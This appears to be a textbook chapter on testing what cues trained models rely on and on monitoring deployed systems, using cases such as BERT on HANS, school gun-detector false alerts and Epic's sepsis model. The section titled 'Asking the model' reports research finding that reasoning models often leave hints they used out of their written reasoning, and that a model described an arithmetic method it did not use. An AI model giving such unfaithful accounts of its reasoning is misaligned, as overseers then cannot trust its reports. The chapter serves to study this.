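An edit can also remove something that the intended rule needs. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) replaced meaningful names in questions about cause and effect with placeholders, so that "smoking" became "X1". In one set of questions, CLadder, the text supplies the probabilities needed for the answer, so the names should not matter. On CLadder questions about the effects of an intervention, five small models' average accuracy fell from 61.8% to 54.2%. On similar questions that already used made-up words, the average change was about zero, so the placeholders themselves probably did not cause the drop. This is good evidence that the models replaced some of the calculation with what they knew about subjects like smoking and cancer.

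Nine larger models lost 29.6 points on CRASS and 18.0 on e-CARE, two other sets of questions. These drops are bigger but much less informative, because many of the questions require everyday knowledge and the method replaced every noun in them. A person who doesn't know what X1 and X2 are could not work out what would happen either. The models also had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so they might have done better on both the original and altered questions if allowed to.

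### Removing the cue and retraining

Deleting a cue from the test inputs shows whether a trained model depends on it. Retraining on data without the cue produces a new model, whose success shows that the task can be done without the cue, but not whether the original model used it.

Developers can also leave the cue in the training data and make it unreliable. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training data, increasing its size by about 8%. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS and did no worse on MNLI, so its design had not caused its earlier errors on HANS.

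BERT could have memorised the templates, though, so they repeated the training with some templates left out. It got 100% on sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped, without having seen any in training. But in another run it scored 0% on passive pairs where the second sentence does follow from the first. It had apparently replaced the old shortcut with a new one, probably because the training data still included many passive pairs where the second sentence does not follow.

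#### Employment tribunal decisions

Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, used several of these tests on models that predict the outcomes of claims in the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. A useful prediction must rely on what is known before the decision, but the available texts are judgments written afterwards, and even a summary of the facts may reveal who won. The researchers collected 33,158 claims and used a language model to extract a short description of each. The prediction models received this description and a summary of the facts, and predicted a win, a loss or another outcome.

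Legal experts read the 1,128 test claims and marked 289 of them as revealing the outcome. All but one of the standard classifiers did better on these claims than on the rest, a difference that Watson and colleagues call the leakage gap. The exception considered words one at a time, so it could not use a phrase such as "was unfairly dismissed". This is consistent with the other models relying on revealing phrases. But the marked claims might also have been easier for other reasons, such as one side having an obviously stronger case.

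Watson and colleagues therefore deleted the phrases. Their best classifier used 5,000 three-word phrases, and a language model flagged 200 of these as revealing the outcome. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Test | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Original classifier | 62.27 |
| Original classifier, flagged phrases deleted from test texts | 60.85 |
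| Classifier retrained without the flagged phrases | 61.62 |
| Classifier trained on the flagged phrases alone | 56.07 |
| Legal experts with the same summaries | About 51 |

A classifier given only the flagged phrases nearly matches the original score, but deleting those phrases barely lowers it. This can happen if other phrases contain the same information. Only the deletion test measures how much the original classifier relied on the flagged phrases. Watson and colleagues take the drop of 1.42 points as evidence of reliance. A drop of that size in accuracy would be about 16 of the 1,128 claims, so the reliance looks modest.

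The classifier may have relied more heavily on revealing language than this suggests. Three-word phrases overlap, so deleting "claimant failed to" could leave an overlapping phrase that reveals the same thing. Some flagged phrases may also be legitimate. For example, "unauthorised deduction from" had a large weight in predicting wins, but it looks like part of the name of a common kind of claim. When two lawyers checked a sample of 30 phrases, one agreed with the language model on 53% and the other on 67%. The language model had flagged 20 of those 30, so a reviewer who called every phrase revealing would also have agreed with it on 67%.

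Training on documents written before the decision would avoid these problems, but researchers can rarely get them. Watson and colleagues cite an earlier study of the European Court of Human Rights in which using such documents led to lower scores. Part of the drop may have occurred because the documents lacked facts that the court learned later.

### An available cue that the model did not learn

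Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, trained sound classifiers on data that could teach them five shortcuts. For example, they trained one classifier to recognise applause using applause clips that all contained laughter and clips of other sounds that were not chosen for containing laughter. They trained a second classifier using applause clips without laughter. They did the same for birds with wind, cars with male speech, liquids with female speech, and dogs with clocks.

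They then tested each classifier on clips with and without the companion sound. The table shows the change in recall. Recall here is the average of two figures, the share of target clips and the share of non-target clips that the classifier got right.

| Target and companion sound | Change without the companion, if trained with it | Change without the companion, if trained without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
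| Applause and laughter | −7.5 points | +9.8 points |
| Bird and wind | −17.6 points | −8.3 points |
| Car and male speech | −13.0 points | −0.6 points |
| Liquid and female speech | −26.8 points | 0.0 points |
| Dog and clock | +0.6 points | +3.5 points |

Bolaños and colleagues conclude that the classifiers learned four of the five shortcuts. The classifier trained on dogs with clocks did no worse without the clocks (p = 0.433), although the clock was as available in its training clips as laughter was in the applause clips. Someone who had inspected only the training data would have predicted that the classifier used the clock as a shortcut. Each test set had about 50 dog clips, so the test could have missed a slight reliance on the clock.

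The last column matters because the clips with and without a companion sound are different recordings. A classifier that had never learned to associate birds with wind also did 8.3 points worse on the windless bird clips, so those clips were probably harder for other reasons, and about half of the drop for birds may be unrelated to the shortcut. For applause, the same comparison strengthens the evidence for a shortcut, because the classifier trained without laughter did better on the clips that the other classifier did worse on.

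### Evidence from inside the model

When two rules predict the same outputs on all the available inputs, examining the model's internals can sometimes show which one it uses. The example of the horse classifier and the copyright tag comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, by Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019). About a fifth of the horse photographs in the training data carried a tag naming their source. Photographs from one source may also share scenery, lighting or style, and a score could not show whether the classifier used the tag or one of these other features. Heatmaps highlighted the corner with the tag.

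Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the images and confirmed what the heatmap had suggested. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they added the tag to a picture of a car, it classified the picture as a horse. They also grouped the heatmaps of many images by similarity, and found that the classifier used the tag in some horse pictures, and a horse with its rider or the hurdles of a riding course in others. This is another example of a model that had learned several rules.

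More detailed methods try to trace the model's computation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, examines why Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes invents facts about people with familiar names, although it usually declines to answer questions about unfamiliar people. The paper presents evidence that these errors come from a failure in the mechanism for declining, rather than from false facts stored in the model. Some internal features, active by default, lead the model to decline, and features that respond to familiar names suppress them. If a name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact, the suppression can still happen, and the model then guesses.

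The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. When they did this for a made-up man called Michael Batkin, the model stopped declining to answer and claimed that he played chess. This is much stronger evidence than a match between the account and the errors, because they changed the proposed cause and produced the predicted mistake. The account is still partial. Their method works on a simplified copy of the model, and they report that it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

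Internal evidence is less reliable when nobody knows what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained image models to depend on planted cues. They tested whether three kinds of explanation, including heatmaps, would reveal the cues to someone who did not know about them. The explanations were ineffective, especially for cues that are not distinct objects, such as a blurred background. Heatmaps also sometimes suggested that a model relied on a cue when it did not. A heatmap therefore cannot rule out that a model relies on a spurious cue, and any reliance it suggests needs to be confirmed by editing the image.

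Bolaños and colleagues had more success with sounds. Their method silences parts of a clip to find which moments affect the classifier's answer, then has six audio models describe those moments and keeps the descriptions that at least three models agree on. This identified laughter and both kinds of speech, but it described the wind only as "continuous sound", so a person would have had to listen to the clips to identify it.

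### Asking the model

Researchers can also ask a language model why it gave an answer, and reasoning models write out their reasoning before answering. If these accounts were complete, most of the tests above would be unnecessary.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models mention the cues they use. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option, and compared each answer with the model's answer to the same question without the hint. If the model switched to the hinted option, it had probably used the hint. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 only 39%. A cue that a model mentions is a useful lead, but the lack of any mention is only weak evidence that the model didn't use one. Newer models may mention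 such cues more often.

A self-explanation can also describe a procedure that the model did not use. Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one that approximated the sum and one that worked out its last digit, which together gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Brown and Burton could infer subtraction procedures from errors, but here the answer was right, so there was no error to use. Even on sums the model got wrong, its explanation would have been another hypothesis to test.

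## Unexpected alerts and monitoring alarms

Testing a rule requires a hypothesis, and once a model is in use, an unexpected output often suggests one. That output is often an alert, such as a warning of a possible gun in a corridor or of a patient who may have sepsis. Engineers also set up monitoring alarms, which warn about the model itself, for example that its camera images have become darker than the training images. Someone can check an alert by looking at the corridor or the patient. A monitoring alarm needs a different check, because it can be right that the images are darker while the model works as well as before.

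### The alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, eating a packet of Doritos while they waited for a lift home after football practice. The school's cameras were connected to an Omnilert gun detector, which searches video frames for people and for nearby objects that resemble firearms. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) explains that Omnilert's staff review any detection above a set threshold before sending it to the school.

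Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 pm | Two district safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 pm | The first police officer arrives |

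Officers approached Allen with guns drawn, handcuffed and searched him, and found no weapon. Accounts differ on what happened to his three friends. The students' lawsuit alleges that officers handcuffed and searched all four, while CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag for* reports that police detained all four but searched only one.

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated why police came seventeen minutes after officials had cancelled the alert. According to The Baltimore Banner, fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened the alert as a text message, followed the link to the video, and paused the video to enlarge the image. The investigators found that zooming in on a phone could make someone overlook the cancellation message. The principal told them she noticed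 the message only after speaking to police who had already cleared the school grounds.

Three separate decisions led to the armed response. The software flagged an image, a reviewer at Omnilert forwarded the alert, and the principal reported it after others had cancelled it. Only the first decision is evidence about the model. If the principal had seen the cancellation, the software would have made the same error, but probably nobody outside the district would have heard of it.

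The Baltimore Sun (2025) reported that Omnilert called the alert a false positive but said the system had responded as designed. In CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders calling*, the superintendent similarly said that the software is supposed to look for certain characteristics and leave people to verify them. This is a reasonable defence of having software flag many possible threats for people to check, but it doesn't show which characteristics the software responded to.

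### What set off the alert

A company spokesperson told The Banner that the lighting on the packet and other problems in the image made it look like a gun. The inspector general's report instead attributed the perceived threat to the position and angle of the student's hand, and said the software had not detected a blue crisp packet as a threat. In the image, something extended slightly beyond his fingers near the hip or pocket. Allen said in Tom's Hardware's *Cops alerted by AI gun detection system arrest high school student holding* (2025) that he had two hands on the packet and one finger out.

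Both accounts could be partly right. Matthews, whose article Newsweek produced with an AI assistant, writes that the inspector also mentioned that the object was reflective. The detector may have required both a shiny object and a hand in that position.

Staged video could separate these possibilities. Someone would sit on the same bench at the same time of evening, in front of the same camera, with either the original packet or a dull one of the same shape and colour, and hold it in different ways:

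| Staged clip | If lighting alone caused it | If the hand alone caused it | If it took both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shiny packet, original hand position | Alert | Alert | Alert |
| Dull packet, original hand position | No alert | Alert | No alert |
| Shiny packet, flat on an open palm | Alert | No alert | No alert |
| Dull packet, flat on an open palm | No alert | No alert | No alert |

The top row checks that the staging reproduces the original error, and the two middle rows distinguish the explanations. Each clip would need several repeats, because small changes in light or posture between frames could change the result in a borderline case. The testers should also record the detector's score. International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police After Four* reports the lawsuit's claim that the original alert had a 90% confidence rating. A dull packet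 might lower that rating considerably and still produce an alert, so recording only whether there was an alert would miss the change.

A quicker test would be to edit the original frame, first removing the reflection and then changing the hand, and rerun the detector after each edit. Omnilert could do this because it has the software, but neither The Banner nor Matthews reports that anyone has. The inspector's account of what looks like a gun in the picture is more detailed than the company's, but it is still a hypothesis about what the detector used.

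The same caution applies to the inspector's finding on race. Allen is Black, and his family suspected racial bias. The report concluded that the software had shown none, because it does not consider a person's race or gender and focuses on a moving object. This is weak evidence, since Amazon's hiring tool was not given names and still used gender. A gun detector could raise more false alerts for one group if, for example, the contrast between hand and object affects its accuracy. Showing that it does not would require comparing false alerts per hour on camera across groups, or testing staged clips in which only the person changes. Allen's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police on white students. Testing the software could not answer that question, because it concerns her decision.

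The four students sued in November 2026. The defendants are the company, the county, its board of education and individual officials, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students. The students allege negligence and unlawful searches. They seek damages and a ban on the detector until the district has better procedures for verifying and cancelling alerts. No court has ruled on the allegations.

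### A clarinet and an undetected pistol

On 9 December 2025, Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown after a detector from another company, ZeroEyes, flagged a student's clarinet. Jacobs explains in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet as* that ZeroEyes also has human analysts confirm each detection before anyone contacts the school or the police, so a person apparently agreed with the software in this case too.

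The clarinet's shape, the student's posture and his clothing could each help explain the alert. A clarinet is long, thin and dark, and News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025) quotes a police report that the boy held it "in the position of a shouldered rifle" while dressed in camouflage. A News 6 summary of the same report adds a tactical vest. If shape alone were enough, band practice in view of a camera should set off the detector regularly, and the school's records would show whether this has happened.

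Posture is a plausible shortcut for a gun detector. In most photographs of armed people, the hands are positioned to hold a gun, so a model could score well in training partly by recognising the hands. The conflict cases would be a person who holds a gun by the barrel and a person who holds a harmless object the way people hold a gun. Both school incidents resemble the second case, but they involved two different products, and the press reported them because of what happened afterwards. They are a reason to test each detector on the conflict cases, but they can't establish that either one uses posture.

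The shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville on 22 January 2025 raises the opposite question. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* describes how a 17-year-old fired ten shots in the cafeteria, killed a student, wounded another and then killed himself. The school had Omnilert's detector running, and it did not detect the gun. The published explanations differ in a way that matters:

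- Omnilert's chief executive said that the gun was not visible, and denied that the system had failed to recognise it, as Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble After It Fails* recounts.
- The company later told Undark that nobody had brandished the gun in view of the cameras *that were running gun detection*, which leaves room for other cameras that were not.
- A lawsuit filed by an injured student in May 2026 quotes a district spokesman as saying that the shooter "wasn't close enough to get an accurate read", according to NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*.

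If the pistol never appeared in any frame that the software processed, the missing alert is no evidence of what the model relies on to detect guns. If the pistol appeared but was too far away, the model received the input and got it wrong. To find out which happened, someone could search the recordings for frames in which a person can make out the pistol, note how large it appears, and run the detector on them.

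### How many alerts are true

The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* states that the inspector general found 99% of the district's alerts to be false positives, and the students' lawsuit makes a similar claim. According to Matthews and The Banner, however, the inspector found that fewer than 1% of the alerts sent to the district required a call to the police. This is a different measure, because an alert can be correct without requiring a call. Matthews notes that some alerts involved replica weapons, and a police officer's holstered pistol would also be a correct detection that required no call. The share of alerts that showed a real gun may therefore be higher than 1%, but we can't tell from the inspector's figure how much higher.

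It also covers only alerts that had already passed a filter. Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring removed 96% of the objects the software first flagged. If that rate applies to the same period, about 4,000 of every 100,000 flagged objects reached the district, and fewer than 40 required the police.

Even a correctly measured share of false alerts would reveal little about the model's rule, because it depends heavily on how rare guns are. Let p be the share of checks in which a gun is visible, s the share of those that produce an alert, and f the share of the other checks that produce one. Then

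share of alerts that are true = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

A hypothetical detector runs on 9,500 cameras, the number the inspector general gave for the district (the district's own statement says over 7,000). It checks each camera once a second for seven hours a day, or about 239 million checks a day in total. If it raises one false alarm per 100 million checks, it produces about 2.4 false alerts a day, or roughly 430 in a 180-day school year. If a gun is visible in two checks during the year and the detector catches it both times, only two of about 432 alerts are true, or 0.5%.

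Where guns are rare enough, a detector that is wrong once in 100 million checks could still have more than 99% of its alerts be false. If the same detector, with the same rule for identifying guns, were used where one check in 1,000 contained a gun, almost every alert would be true.

The content of the false alerts is much more useful. Someone could describe what each of the 430 images shows and compare them with a random sample of frames that produced no alert. If 60% of the false alerts show an object held near the hip and only 3% of the ordinary frames do, hand position may well be a cause. If shiny objects are no more common among the false alerts than elsewhere, lighting is a less likely cause. Repeated alerts from the same object should count as one finding, since a trophy in a display case might produce fifty. Baltimore County already has material for this comparison, because its staff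 have received thousands of alerts since 2023.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have studied their alerts in more detail. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients who get antibiotics early are more likely to survive. Epic, whose software holds the medical records of many American hospitals, supplies a model that repeatedly scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis. The first version was a weighted sum of items in the record, including vital signs, laboratory results, existing illnesses and medication orders.

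Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them. The area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it, was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its documents. At the alert threshold the researchers used, the model caught 33% of the sepsis cases and raised an alert in about 17% of the other stays. Since sepsis developed in 6.6% of stays, these rates imply that 12% of the stays with alerts involved sepsis, which matches what the researchers observed.

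The low share of true alerts is again partly due to the rarity of sepsis, but rarity doesn't explain the AUC of 0.63, which is poor. In *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model Across 9 Networked Hospitals in the US*, Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) found that the AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.73 across hospitals, and that the model tended to do worse at those with more sepsis.

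#### Did it follow the doctors?

Another result from Michigan suggested that the model may have been detecting doctors' own suspicion of sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it identified only 183 to whom clinicians had not given timely antibiotics. Most of its correct alerts were for patients staff were already treating. The record includes the orders doctors place when they suspect sepsis, so the model could score well by relying on those orders, much as the skin lesion classifier used the surgeon's ink.

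Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. They varied which of the model's scores counted:

| Scores included | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| All scores from the hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only scores from before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 |

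The signs of suspicion were antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. Guessing would achieve an AUC of 0.5, so the model gave no useful ranking before the clinicians acted.

This is strong evidence that the alerts added little to what the staff knew, but weaker evidence that the model relied on their orders. Doctors and the model could both have been responding to fever and low blood pressure. The doctors would then have acted as soon as those signs appeared, and excluding every later score would have removed the patients who were easiest to recognise. A direct test would be to delete the orders from a patient's record, keep the vital signs and laboratory results, and recalculate the score. For a weighted sum, anyone with the weights could do this by hand.

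A model that ranks cases poorly may still help when it prompts people to act. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration Using a Provider and Pharmacist Facing Sepsis Early Warning System* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial of Epic's model in one emergency department. Doctors and pharmacists saw the model's warnings for half the patients. The median wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours for those patients and 3.0 hours for the rest. The trial tested the model together with a display and a notified pharmacist, so it is better evidence about the value of the whole arrangement than about the model alone.

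All of these studies concern the first version of the model. In 2022 the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled it, changing the input variables, the definition of when sepsis begins, and the advice on tuning the model to local patients. The old AUCs therefore don't apply to the current version, which may behave differently at each hospital if it is tuned locally. A hospital that uses it can repeat the test by Kamran and colleagues on its own records.

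#### Too many alerts at once

The sepsis model also shows how alerts can serve as a monitoring alarm. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that total alerts rose by 43% in the weeks after the first COVID-19 cases, although the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts, according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021).

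The jump in alerts showed that something had changed but didn't identify the cause. Patients with COVID-19 often have a fever and breathe fast, which would raise a sepsis score under almost any sensible rule, and some of them did develop sepsis. Someone had to check individual alerts to distinguish an increase in sick patients from an increase in errors.

### Monitoring for changes in the data

The log of a model's use limits what anyone can work out later. A useful log contains the input or a way to recover it, the version of the model, the score and the threshold, the time and the device, and what people did about the output and found. For the Kenwood alert, that would mean the neighbouring video frames, the Omnilert reviewer's decision and the time at which each recipient opened the cancellation. A log should also keep a random sample of cases that produced no alert. Otherwise nobody can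 compare false alerts with ordinary cases or look for misses. (Some outcomes never become known at all.)

Engineers usually distinguish three kinds of distribution shift:

| What changes | Example | What is needed to detect it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The inputs (covariate shift) | A new scanner produces darker X-rays | Inputs |
| How common each correct answer is (label shift) | Pneumonia becomes more common in winter | Labels, or an estimate from the model's outputs |
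| The relation between inputs and correct answers (concept shift) | Spammers start writing like banks | Labels |

In practice they often occur together. More pneumonia in winter also means more X-rays with signs of pneumonia, so the inputs change too.

A common measure of change in the inputs is the population stability index (PSI), which comes from credit scoring. It sorts cases into groups and compares each group's share before and after:

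PSI = sum over groups of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share).

Suppose 80% of a hospital's X-rays come from the radiology department and 20% from portable machines at the bedside, and the shares then move to 60% and 40%. The radiology X-rays contribute −0.2 × ln(0.75), or 0.058, to the population stability index (PSI), and the portable ones contribute 0.2 × ln(2), or 0.139, for a total of about 0.20. By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 indicates a negligible change and one above 0.25 indicates a major change, so this would count as moderate.

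These thresholds for the population stability index (PSI) are not adjusted for sample size. With ten equal groups and only 100 cases in each period, the PSI averages about 0.2 even when nothing has changed. The index also depends on which features the team monitors and how it groups their values.

A more serious problem is that input monitoring can miss the change that matters. In the invented example of the scanner that prints a marker, half of the images at each hospital carry the marker, so its PSI is exactly zero. Yet the marker rule, which did very well at the first hospital, is no better than guessing at the second, and only labels would reveal the difference.

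When labels are available, such a change is also a natural experiment on what the model relies on. If the first hospital moves the scanner to another ward and the model's accuracy collapses in the same week, there is good reason to suspect that the model relied on the marker. If accuracy stays the same, the model probably doesn't depend much on the marker. Staged tests are still better, because other things may have changed in the same week.

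### When accuracy falls but the model has not changed

A deployed model's parameters stay the same unless someone retrains or replaces it. A fall in accuracy therefore comes from a change in the cases or the labels, and it can happen even if the model is just as accurate as before on every kind of case.

Suppose the hospital's model is right on 95% of X-rays from the radiology department and 70% of those from the bedside. With the original shares of 80% and 20%, overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. When the shares move to 60% and 40%, it falls to 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70% = 85%, even though the model's accuracy on each group hasn't changed.

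To separate the two possible causes, someone can split the change into two sums over the slices:

change in accuracy = sum of (new share − old share) × old accuracy + sum of new share × (new accuracy − old accuracy).

The first sum is the effect of the case mix, here −0.2 × 95 + 0.2 × 70, or −5 points. The second is the effect of changes within slices, here zero. If the shares had stayed at 80% and 20% while accuracy on the department's X-rays fell from 95% to 88.75%, overall accuracy would also have dropped to 85%, but the whole loss would be in the second sum. It would then make sense to look for something new in the department's images, such as a different scanner, or for a change in how doctors assign the labels.

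A drop in performance caused by the case mix is still a problem, because the model was already wrong on 30% of bedside X-rays when the hospital installed it, and the new mix only made those errors more visible. The model may have learned a shortcut, or bedside X-rays may be harder to read.

Overall accuracy can also hide a drop in performance. If the shares later return to 80% and 20% while accuracy in both slices drops by five points, the total is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 65%, which is still 85%. A team that watched only overall accuracy might conclude that the model was stable.

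The accuracy of the split depends on how the data is sliced. The department's X-rays may include a difficult group, such as children, and if that group grows, the formula will count the resulting loss as a change within the slice. Verma had a similar problem in the fake-news audit, where a change in the share of fake articles caused much of the fall in the score.

Some alarms are due to chance. In a month with 200 labelled cases, a model with a true accuracy of 90% has a little under a 2% chance of scoring 85% or less. That is rare for one model checked once, but a team that checks 50 slices of that size every month should expect nearly one such false alarm a month. The team therefore needs to retest any suspicious slice on new cases.

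### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime. Organisations that use such a system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Providers must report a serious incident to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of it. Under a July 2026 amendment, most of these duties will not apply until December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). European law on medical devices already requires manufacturers to monitor their products in use.

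The United States has no general federal law that requires organisations to monitor AI models, so the duties depend on the product. A manufacturer of a medical device must tell the Food and Drug Administration within 30 days of learning that the device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends monitoring models in use, but it is voluntary. For weapons detectors in schools, regulators have relied on consumer protection law. Undark describes a 2024 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission that barred Evolv, a maker of entrance scanners, from making unsupported claims about its products and required it to let schools cancel their contracts.

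## What deployment feedback reveals and what it hides

Telling whether a deployed model has become less accurate requires knowing some of the right answers. These have to come from deployment feedback, and each kind of feedback covers only some of the model's errors.

| Feedback | Who produces it | When it arrives | Errors it can show | Errors it tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcomes | Whoever records what happened | Seconds for a click, years for a loan | Predictions that turn out wrong | Errors where the decision prevented or changed the outcome |
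| Corrections | Staff or users who change an output | Often the same day | Mistakes a reviewer notices | Mistakes the reviewer would also make |
| Complaints | People an error bothers | Days to months | Harmful or irritating errors | Errors nobody notices or minds |
| Ratings | Users who choose to rate | Seconds | Answers users dislike | Wrong answers users like |
| Logs | The software | At once | Changes in what the model does | Errors that only an outside check would reveal |

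A lack of corrections is hard to interpret. Suppose a model drafts 1,000 medical letters and gets 100 wrong, and doctors correct 60 of them. The recorded error rate is 6%, because the other 40 wrong letters look like correct ones in the records. If the doctors come to trust the model and correct only 30, the error rate will seem to have halved. To estimate the real rate, a second doctor could check a random 100 of the 940 letters that nobody corrected, and would find about four errors.

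The number of complaints or low ratings depends on how often an error happens, how annoying it is, and how many people use the system. Complaints are therefore better for suggesting which errors to look for than for measuring how often they happen. Logs cover every case and can be used to calculate an error's rate, but only if someone knows which error to count.

### Selective labels

Suppose a bank's model scores 1,000 loan applicants and the bank rejects the 300 with the worst scores, though 240 of them would have repaid.

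| Decision | Would repay | Would default | What the bank learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 700 approved | 630 | 70 | Every outcome |
| 300 rejected | 240 | 60 | Nothing |

The bank sees that 90% of its approvals were right, but the model was right about only 690 of the 1,000 applicants. A rule that approved everyone would have been right about 870. The model rejected 240 applicants who would have repaid, and these errors will never appear in the repayment records.

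This is the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines whether anyone learns the right answer. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, hiring, financial auditing and content moderation. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision system it is supposed to improve. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) adds that nobody can determine the average error over all applicants from such data without further assumptions. In the bank's case, the model's accuracy could be anywhere from 63%, if all the rejected applicants would have repaid, to 93%, if none would have.

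The direct remedy is to approve a random sample of the rejected applicants. If the bank lent to 30 of the 300, about 24 would repay and about six would default. It could then estimate with 95% confidence that between 63% and 90% of all 300 would repay. Lending to 100 would narrow the range to between 71% and 87%, but about 20 would default.

The bank also needs this estimate to decide whether its cutoff makes sense. If it lent to all 300, 240 people would repay and 60 would default. The bank would lose money if each default cost as much as ten repaid loans earn, because the losses would equal the earnings from 600 repaid loans. It would make money if each default cost as much as three repaid loans earn, because the losses would equal the earnings from only 180.

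Random approval is much harder to defend when a judge is deciding whether to release a defendant who may be dangerous. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) instead uses differences between decision-makers. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict judge would have detained, and the court learns how they behave. For a fair comparison, the court has to assign cases to judges without regard to risk. The court still learns nothing about defendants whom every judge would detain.

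Standard statistical corrections also can't help with a type of applicant the bank always rejects, because they work by giving extra weight to approved applicants who resemble the rejected ones. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes using experts' decisions in place of some of the missing outcomes when the experts consistently agree. The model will then copy any mistake that all the experts make.

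Lenders often guess how rejected applicants would have behaved and add these guesses to the training data. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) developed a method of this kind but found it had only modest potential to improve credit models. They consider correcting the evaluation much more promising, so that a lender at least knows how good its model is.

### Treatment that changes the outcome

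A recorded outcome can still be misleading. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One system, which learned readable rules, learned that asthma lowered the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often than others in the data, because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well.

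A test on such records would not catch the problem. Suppose that with ordinary care, 20% of the asthma patients and 10% of the others would die, and that intensive care lowers the figure for asthma patients to 5%. A model trained on the records would give asthma patients a 5% risk, and new records from the same hospitals would show the same rate. The error would show up only after a hospital used the prediction to send asthma patients home.

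The most accurate model in the project was a neural network. It had probably learned the same pattern, but nobody could read what it had learned, so the researchers judged it too risky and chose a simpler model. Caruana and colleagues recommend models that show the effect of each input separately, so that a doctor can spot the effect of asthma and change it. This relies on the doctor's knowledge to make up for the missing data, and the doctor can catch only the effects that look wrong.

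Doctors chose the treatment in these hospitals, but a model can also cause the treatment that changes the outcome. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that a prediction used by an institution is an intervention and should be evaluated as one. Their examples include tools that identify students at risk of dropping out. They cite a six-year randomised trial in which data-driven advising raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points.

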